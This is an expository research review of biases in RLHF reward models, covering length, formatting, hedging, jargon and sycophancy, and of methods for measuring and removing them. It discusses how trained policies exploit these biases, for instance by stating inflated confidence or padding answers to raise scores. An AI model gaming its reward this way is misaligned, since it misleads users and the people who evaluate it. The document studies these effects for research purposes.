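The remaining test, where the true effect was unknown, measured how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. Reber and colleagues made the helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex too. This should not change the effect of helpfulness itself on ArmoRM's reward, but the naive estimate kept rising. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and those from double rewrites were more stable.

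A stable estimate can still be wrong. If GPT-4o adds a useful example every time it lengthens an answer, the error is the same in every sample, and reshuffling the sample will not reveal it. The DistilBERT test has a known answer for length, and the result suggests that GPT-4o's longer reviews are not noticeably more positive. But the test does not show whether they are more informative or more awkward, either of which could change a real reward model's score.

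### Length bias in existing reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models that had done well on RewardBench: FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from NCSOFT. They estimated the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment in standard deviations, to compare them across models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations".

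NCSOFT's developers designed their reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The naive estimates suggest a clear improvement, but RATE's suggest a smaller one. FsfairX may have been less biased than the developers believed. RATE also suggests that their correction may have introduced an unintended penalty for complexity.

The appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four originally short and four originally long. Averaging the differences gives these estimates of the effect of length:

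| Original answers | Single rewrites | Double rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long ones | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the two methods gave very different results. The longer version scored higher than the shorter one in all eight cases with single rewrites, but in only five with double rewrites, where the average difference was about a ninth as large.

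Tidying explains the figures for the short answers well, but not those for the long answers. Lengthening and tidying the short answers raised their scores considerably, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4o shortened them again. For long answers, tidying should raise the scores of the shortened versions relative to the originals, making the single-rewrite estimate too low. Instead, that estimate is higher than the double-rewrite one.

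GPT-4o may have removed useful content when it shortened these answers. The two answers whose scores fell the most, one comparing baseball with cricket and one about the website Digg, scored slightly lower still when GPT-4o lengthened them again. If the scores had fallen because the answers were shorter, restoring the length should have raised them somewhat.

The two methods disagree about the sign of length's effect in another ELI5 example, which asks why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The original answer had about 70 words and scored 0.113, the longer version had nearly 120 and scored 0.127, and the second rewrite had under 60 and scored 0.138. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is therefore +0.014, and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.011.

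But the second rewrite also dropped a leftover link placeholder that the first had kept, so the incidental changes did not cancel in this case, though they only need to cancel on average. The length difference also varies, because "longer" and "shorter" do not specify a fixed amount. The answers being compared differ by about 60 words with the double rewrite and about 45 with the single rewrite.

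### How much this weakens the causal Goodhart account

Premise 2 is that lengthening an answer raises its score. If a reward model gives long answers high scores mostly because of their content, padding will raise the score only a little. There would then have to be another reason why policies write more, such as the training algorithm or extra content that the reward model does reward. The RATE results are a serious objection to any version of the causal Goodhart account that relies on correlations between length and score to support premise 2.

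These results don't refute the premise in general, since they cover only three reward models and NCSOFT's was built to avoid length bias. Lamparth and colleagues say that reward models' scores correlate with length independently of content quality, "from the first language model applications of RLHF to today". They cite a series of studies, but a correlation can mislead if the study didn't measure content quality well. Later experiments with edited answers give more direct evidence about both reward models and human readers.

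A smaller effect can still matter, because optimization can make a policy consistently produce a feature that raises scores only slightly. The policy may also lengthen its answers by far more than GPT-4o did in a single rewrite. RATE treats length as a feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it doesn't estimate how the score would change if an answer grew from 100 words to 1,000.

Length may also be too broad a category. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that features chosen in advance can miss the specific behaviours that a reward model responds to. They had GPT-4o propose such behaviours to explain why the reward model FsfairX scored one answer above another. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as predicted for only 36% of the proposals. The figure was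 48% for a language model they trained on the results of such tests.

He and colleagues used single rewrites, but requiring both the addition and the removal to work gives some protection against tidying. If tidying raises scores, it makes an addition more likely to pass and a removal less likely to. The low success rate is another reason to distrust explanations based on reading high-scoring and low-scoring answers, including the explanation that the reward model likes length. But a reward model could still strongly favour one way of lengthening an answer, such as adding a summary at the end, even if the average effect of length is small.

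The evidence for premise 2 is stronger for bold text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX nearly always scored the bold version of an answer higher, and removing bold text is much less likely to change other features of the answer than a GPT-4o rewrite is. FsfairX may therefore reward bold text strongly but length itself little or not at all.

Reber and colleagues themselves caution that RATE measures a reward model in isolation. They consider it unclear how the reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a language model trained on that reward. A policy whose answers hardly ever contain a feature may never learn to use it, even if it would raise the score considerably. That is probably why bold text spread much less with offline DPO than with iterative DPO in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although both used the same reward model.

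## What controlled edits show in recent reward models

Reber and colleagues used double rewrites to test reward models from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train such models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent. Three of the recent ones belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models share a training procedure but start from different language models, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, uses an older language model called DeBERTa.

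### Longer solutions to the same problem

Fein and colleagues used school maths problems because a correct solution stays correct at any length. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much more verbose while keeping the final answer, which raised the average to 477 words. If length does not affect a reward model's scores, the two correct versions should outscore the incorrect solution equally often.

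| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the solutions had similar lengths, DeBERTa did no better than chance. Its 83.7% for verbose solutions is the highest figure in that column, but apparently because it favors longer answers, not because it can judge the arithmetic. The four recent models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model ranked a correct solution below an incorrect one 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when the correct one was verbose.

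Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data, which the developers of the newer models had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. This fits the idea that reward models learn their biases from correlations in the data, since changing the data seems to have reversed the bias. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted pairs, because DeBERTa also differs from the other four models in age and architecture, and nobody trained the same model on both kinds of data.

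A correct solution should score higher than an incorrect one, however tedious it is, even if it is reasonable for the newer models to give lower scores to tedious explanations. A small language model wrote the verbose versions, and if it sometimes muddled the reasoning, some of the penalty would be due to muddled reasoning rather than verbosity. A second rewrite, as in RATE, might have cancelled part of that effect.

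The reversed sign means that premise 2, that lengthening an answer raises its score, is false for these four models and this kind of lengthening. If a policy trained against one of them still wrote longer maths solutions, a reward for padding could not be the reason. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours length and subtracted a length penalty would make the existing error worse.

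Simple correlations would not have shown the reversal. On RewardBench 2, scores rise with length for all five models, even AllenAI's, which heavily penalizes verbose solutions. One reason may be that the long answers there respond to prompts that get higher scores generally.

Fein and colleagues had each reward model score 64 answers to the same prompt, all from one small language model, to remove the effect of differences between prompts. On maths problems, the correlation between length and score was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the recent models. On general prompts, it was 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models and −0.06 for AllenAI's. The Skywork models may therefore still reward some kinds of length in ordinary conversation, though the longer answers may also have contained more information.

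### A hedge in front of a fixed answer

The bias towards confident wording has not reversed. To measure it, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. A reward model that knows the subject should give scores in this order:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

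Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful and an incorrect answer less misleading. A reward model should therefore still rank a hedged correct answer above an incorrect one, and a hedged mistake above an unhedged one.

The reward models mostly did not follow this order. When the correct answer was hedged, it beat an incorrect one less often. The drop averaged 22.6 percentage points, with 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 for the recent models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt incorrect one only 46% of the time. When both versions were incorrect, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on the PlausibleQA dataset, where it scored the hedged incorrect answer higher 63% of the time.

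### When confidence is information and when it is tone

As in the paint example, hedging improves an answer that is likely enough to be wrong. A reward model should therefore tend to score the hedged version higher when it is uncertain about the facts, and the blunt version higher when it is confident in the answer.

Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions where a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those where it did not. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had not. This preference hardly depended on whether the model ranked the answers correctly, so it looks like a response to tone.

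A reward model could learn such a preference just from being trained to predict quality. People usually hedge because they are unsure, and unsure people are wrong more often. Suppose that 80% of blunt answers in a dataset are right and 50% of hedged ones are. A reward model that cannot check the facts will then predict quality better if it scores hedged answers lower. Knowledge would be the common cause of confident wording and correct answers, just as informativeness was for length and quality. Adding the same hedge to right and wrong answers breaks the link between wording and correctness, and so does a policy that learns to drop "probably" everywhere. But the experiment only measured finished reward models, so it can't show that they acquired the bias in this way.

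In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence affects reward model scores. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from the benchmark RewardBench, under an instruction that explained the scale. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about the answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, whether the answer was the benchmark's preferred or rejected one. When the preferred answer had a low number and the rejected one a high number, the models chose the rejected answer far more often. The effect was weaker but still present without the instruction.

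According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models can't have been trained on many pairs in which "Confidence: 9" beat "Confidence: 2". Their preference for high stated confidence may have carried over from confident prose, or from text in which a higher score out of ten means better. Because some reward models favoured particular numbers, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" instead. They then measured the correlation between the level a reward model favoured for an answer and whether the model had picked the right answer. It was zero for DeBERTa and ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the recent models. In those with higher correlations, the response to stated confidence therefore contains some information about whether the model's choice was correct.

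Leng and colleagues also used PPO to train three policies from Llama3-8B. For the first, the ordinary version, no training prompt asked for a confidence rating. For the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the biased reward model scored the ratings as well. The third used the same prompts as the second, but they had fine-tuned its reward model to favour high ratings on preferred answers and low ratings on rejected ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.17 for the first policy, 0.22 for the second and 0.12 for the third. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%.

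With short answers, the errors came in that order on five of the six tests. The reward model's bias did the most harm when the policy could exploit it during training, and correcting the bias removed the harm. This is good evidence that the reward caused the overconfident ratings, at least for numbers the policy was told to supply.

### Crossing correctness with style

Bold text and lists are easy to add to both right and wrong answers, so a test can set formatting against correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,327 prompts about chat, maths, coding and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, the researchers had factual errors inserted into copies, and people checked both versions.

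Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a comparison as easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, hard when the incorrect answer does, and normal when the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

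The table shows results from the original test and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The last two columns are a rough calculation. Suppose that a correct answer has an advantage of c over an incorrect one, that a more elaborate style is worth s, and that the difference in scores also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$\text{easy accuracy} = \Phi(c + s), \qquad \text{hard accuracy} = \Phi(c - s),$$

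where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two accuracies determine c and s.

| Reward model | Year of test | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
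| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The older Skywork model had the best average score in 2024, yet style affected its scores slightly more than correctness did, and its hard accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. By 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had reached 70.1%. Changing only c between these two models would have raised hard accuracy to about 62%, and changing only s would have raised it to about 55%. Most of the progress thus seems to come from detecting errors better, and less of it from being less sensitive to style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still used RM-Bench in November 2026.

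SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, did better when the incorrect answer had the fancier style. So at least one model already had a reversed bias in 2024, although this was unusual among the leading models.

The two Qwen3 models in the table, which penalized verbose maths solutions in the experiment by Fein and colleagues, still favour longer and more formatted answers on RM-Bench. This could be because the two tests lengthen answers differently. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarizing the detailed ones. Correct concise answers in chat average 40 tokens, against 351 for detailed plain text, so the summaries must leave out many facts. The verbose maths solutions mostly use more words for the same steps, and a reward model can mark down that padding while favouring extra content and formatting.

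Some of the accuracy on the easy comparisons also comes from style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found that existing length corrections raised accuracy on the hard comparisons and lowered it on the easy ones. This would be expected if the corrections reduced s and changed c little.

### Biases that lie along one direction

Just before its final layer, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The score is typically a weighted sum of these numbers. To find where verbosity is represented, Fein and colleagues averaged h over the verbose maths solutions and subtracted the average over the concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

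$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If w is the vector of weights that turns h into a score, this changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p). It removes either a reward or a penalty for verbosity, and nobody has to know beforehand which one the model has.

After this change, DeBERTa's win rate for verbose correct solutions fell from 84% to 47%, and AllenAI's rose from 56% to 76%. Win rates for concise solutions moved by less than four points in every model. The same method, with a direction for hedging, reduced the average penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. The method also weakened a bias towards options at particular positions in a list, though less reliably.

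Removing a direction worked badly for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's suggested answer. Without the edit, on questions that a reward model could otherwise get right, it scored agreement with a wrong suggestion above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this rate from 37% to 16% for Skywork-Qwen-8B on the BigBench dataset. But the direction also contained useful agreement, so when the user was right and the reward model would have been wrong, its rate of following the user fell from 57% to 17%.

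Fein and colleagues put model style in the same resistant group. They measured how likely an answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

To check the division, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish two kinds of answer using h, then removed the direction it used and trained a second classifier. They report the chance that each classifier ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For verbosity in the AllenAI model, this chance fell from 0.996 to 0.509 after the removal, so almost all the information that distinguished the answers lay along one direction. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B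 it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so even verbosity can occupy several directions.

The figures for model style fit the division less well. They started lower, between 0.66 and 0.85, but in four of the five reward models they fell to about 0.54 after a single removal, much as the figures for hedging did. There is stronger evidence that sycophancy is different. The first classifier often did poorly at distinguishing helpful from harmful agreement, which explains why removing one removed the other.

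The causal account usually treats length, formatting and confidence as separate causes of a higher score. The result supports this for padding and hedging, because subtracting their contribution leaves the rest of the judgement nearly intact. Treating agreement as a separate cause makes less sense, because its value depends on whether the user is right. Stated confidence is an intermediate case. Removing the confidence direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, while full removal in Skywork-Llama-8B lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. The same operation therefore removed mostly tone from the Qwen model but mostly information from the Llama model.

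A policy may change several features at once even when the reward model has separate directions for them, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalized length.

### Features that nobody listed

All these experiments began with a feature the researchers already suspected. He et al. instead used RewardExplainer, a model they trained to propose behaviours that might explain a score. They applied it to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model with 35% hard accuracy on RM-Bench. After testing and grouping the proposals, they identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving answers. The paper illustrates each by editing the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

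| Behaviour | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Gives the 70% figure again in a second sentence |
| Polished wording | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Repeating the user's context | Mentions the earlier accuracy of 68% first |
| Broader scope | Adds a remark about precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
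| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

The changes in the last two rows move a response in opposite directions on any simple scale of confidence, yet both can raise the score. The results for length are also mixed. In RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified a preference for padding and another for plain answers with little unnecessary commentary.

One model from the Skywork-V2 family appears to reward padding that only refers users back to their own prompt, although other members of the family penalized verbose maths solutions. A prompt stated that FM systems are used for entertainment and asked what is used for entertainment. The answer "FM system" scored −1.8. Adding "According to the statement" and making "system" plural raised the score to −0.6. Removing the same phrase from another answer lowered its score from 2.3 to 0.9.

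A proposed behaviour passes their add-and-remove test if the scores move in the right direction, however slightly. He and colleagues therefore also tested whether the behaviours they found could help improve a reward model. They added the behaviours to rejected answers in preference data, so that the worse answer had the superficial advantage, and fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on the edited data. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered behaviours account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

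## Whether people also prefer the longer, formatted or agreeable answer

The edits in the previous section changed reward models' scores, but whether those changes are errors depends on what readers think of the same edits. Premise 3 is that lengthening an answer without changing anything else does not improve it. The main rival view is that people like long, formatted or agreeable answers for their own sake. In that case the reward model has learned their judgement correctly, and any mistake is in the judgement itself or in treating it as a measure of quality.

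### Five features in edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by giving the same pairs of answers to people and to reward models. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

The researchers tested each feature with 100 questions. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they mostly used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one.

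GPT-4o answered each question, and the researchers used RATE's double rewriting to get one version with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because those questions required expertise, and their expectations may have influenced that result.

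The comparison used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. If the human majority chooses the longer answer in 30 of 100 pairs and a model does so in 60, their skews are 30% and 60%. Miscalibration is then at least 30%, and would be 90% if the majority and the model never chose the longer answer in the same pair.

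The table gives averages for four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

| Feature | People prefer the version with more of it | Reward models prefer it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | about 15% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often | 40.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
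| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average, which was 39.4%.

### A different verdict for each feature

People and reward models both nearly always preferred the structured answer, so structure looks like a shared taste. But the low miscalibration doesn't show that the reward models know when a list is suitable. Two judges who each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, without looking at the question, would disagree in

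$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19\%$$

of pairs, which is not much more than the observed 15%.

The second rewrite for this feature should have removed the structure, but the published instruction is the one for removing agreeable language. If the researchers had used that instruction, both versions would have kept their lists. It is probably a copying error, since people would be unlikely to favour one version so strongly if the two looked alike.

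Jargon and vagueness fit the idea of a spurious correlate better. People rejected the jargon in about four pairs out of five. The reward models were close to indifferent, choosing the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, so their error was mostly a failure to penalize it. Choosing at random at that rate would have put them at odds with people in about 49% of the jargon pairs, and they did no better. Only the result for vagueness suggests that the models actively favoured the feature.

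The jargon result also depends on who is reading. GPT-4o was instructed to write for "a technically proficient audience", but the judges were crowd workers. A specialist asking the same question might have preferred the technical version.

People usually preferred the shorter answer, as premise 3 predicts for padding. The majority chose the longer answer in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority (33.7%), a split that chance would produce well under 1% of the time. But individual readers often disagreed, and the published agreement rate implies that all three agreed in only about 16% of those pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would agree 25% of the time, although the option of calling a tie makes unanimity rarer. The majority's choice in any single pair is therefore a weak standard for judging a reward model.

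People show no strong preference for or against sycophantic answers. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did overall, but they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. Three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred the sycophantic answer far more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs. Developers who use preference labels from such judges may therefore train their models to favor agreement more strongly than people do.

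### The training data and the retrained models

To find out where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The average for people combines opposite preferences, because they liked structure and disliked jargon. But the difference suggests that reward models rely on these features more than people do.

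The jargon figures fit premise 1. Technical wording was associated with slightly better answers in the natural data, perhaps because experts use it, but people disliked it when GPT-4o added it to an answer for no reason. Length fits less well, because its correlation with human choices in the training data was about the same as in the edited pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter version. The reward models' preference for longer answers must therefore come from something else, such as the language models they started from or data outside the sample.

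Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences by fine-tuning. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. This took 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
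|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain.

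The training pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, whether or not people like it. This helps when people dislike the feature. But readers also preferred structured answers, so training the reward models out of that preference may have made them agree with people slightly less. The models also chose the longer answer less often, but became hardly any better at predicting when people would prefer it.

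### When readers share the preference but are wrong

People and reward models can share a mistaken preference. Readers may favour lists because they are easier to scan, which is a real benefit, or because they make an answer look thorough. Votes on edited pairs can't distinguish between these two reasons.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reward model that predicted such ratings perfectly would also favour length and correct grammar over accuracy.

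Human preference for longer, formatted or agreeable answers is a serious alternative to the causal Goodhart explanation because it requires no common cause. On this account, raters favor the surface feature itself when they label answers, so a developer might have to change their instructions or give them time and tools to check facts. This account explains less about jargon and padding, which people tended to reject when they saw the two versions side by side. But a rater comparing two answers that differ in depth, on a subject they don't know, may judge differently from one who sees two versions of the same answer.

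### Longer answers with the same information

People may like long answers simply because they contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and is supposed to be independent of length. Information mass is how much information the answer conveys, given the question. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which does not increase when text is repeated.

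In an experiment on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, longer answers did not win when their information mass stayed roughly the same. GPT-4 answered the benchmark's 805 instructions, supplied the baseline and acted as the judge, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50%. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without changing its information mass, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details had similar information mass and lost by a wide margin.

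These are easy cases, however, because neither edit resembles a polite preamble or a closing summary. Hardly any policy learns to print its answer three times, and the padded answers came from an explicit instruction to include irrelevant material. The two parts also aren't cleanly separated. Hu and colleagues attribute the tripled answer's failure to a loss of consistency, so adding length lowered the part that length was not supposed to affect.

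When GPT-4 wrote new answers with more or less detail, information changed along with length. The judge's win rates rose and then fell:

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, length, or something that came with it, seems to have had a real benefit. The drop at the end fits the extremal Goodhart explanation.

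People showed much the same preference for longer answers. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry, who chose GPT-4's concise answers over its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time and its detailed answers over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. When the concise and detailed answers were instead compared with baseline answers of similar length, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. Matching length thus removed about half of each departure from 50%.

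This doesn't contradict the 33.7% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for longer answers. They told GPT-4o to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", while the detailed answers came from a request to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. People seem to like added information and dislike padding, so premise 3 holds for padding but not for length in general.

### Adjusting votes for length and style

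Evaluators have tried to separate the two statistically, without editing any answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's past choices:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\left(m + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + d\right)$$

Here σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After estimating φ, they set ΔL to zero and calculate the resulting win rate.

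The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game. Dubois and colleagues moved one GPT-4 model's ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by changing only how much detail they asked for, while the adjusted rate moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that some had gained their positions by writing long answers that the judge favored.

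LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar method to Chatbot Arena's human votes. It adds terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values for that feature, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

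| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual after normalizing, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears after controlling for length, because answers with many lists are also long.

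This result may be compatible with the 89.5% preference for structure in edited pairs, because those pairs compared a structured answer with an unstructured version of the same content. The votes were between answers that differed in other ways besides their number of lists. A reader may strongly prefer some structure to none but hardly care whether an answer has three lists or five.

With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena, as the site is now called, later extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them, 54% of the time. The site attributes the second result to users sometimes asking a chatbot to "roast" them. In those cases the request determines both the tone and the vote, so a vote for a harsh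 answer is weak evidence that people like harshness.

Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* mentions it as part of the site's ranking method, and LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *Chatbot Arena*, lists it as the text ranking's default view in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes it in its method. But Arena's search ranking went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects in search, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

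### How the adjustment can remove real quality

In the earlier worked example, making a reward independent of length halved the credit for informative answers and penalized padding. Adjusting votes for length can do the same. Quality in that example rises by half a unit per unit of length, although length doesn't affect quality, so a regression without a measure of informativeness gives length a coefficient of ½. A more informative model then loses half its advantage, even if the judges gave no credit for length.

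The coefficient of 0.249 in Chatbot Arena does not prove that voters like length, because voters who cared only about information could also produce a positive coefficient.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict. Removing a mediator's effect gives the correct result only if nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the verdict, but informativeness is unmeasured and affects both. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility, giving the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomized trials of length and formatting for this reason. In May 2026, Arena added a term for bias towards the answer on the left of the screen. Unlike length, position is unrelated to quality if the site assigns it at random, so subtracting its effect should not subtract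 quality.

The human judgements collected by Hu and colleagues show how far the adjusted figures can differ from people's choices. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, and the prompt for those in the last row asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Answers | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | GPT-4, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
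| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

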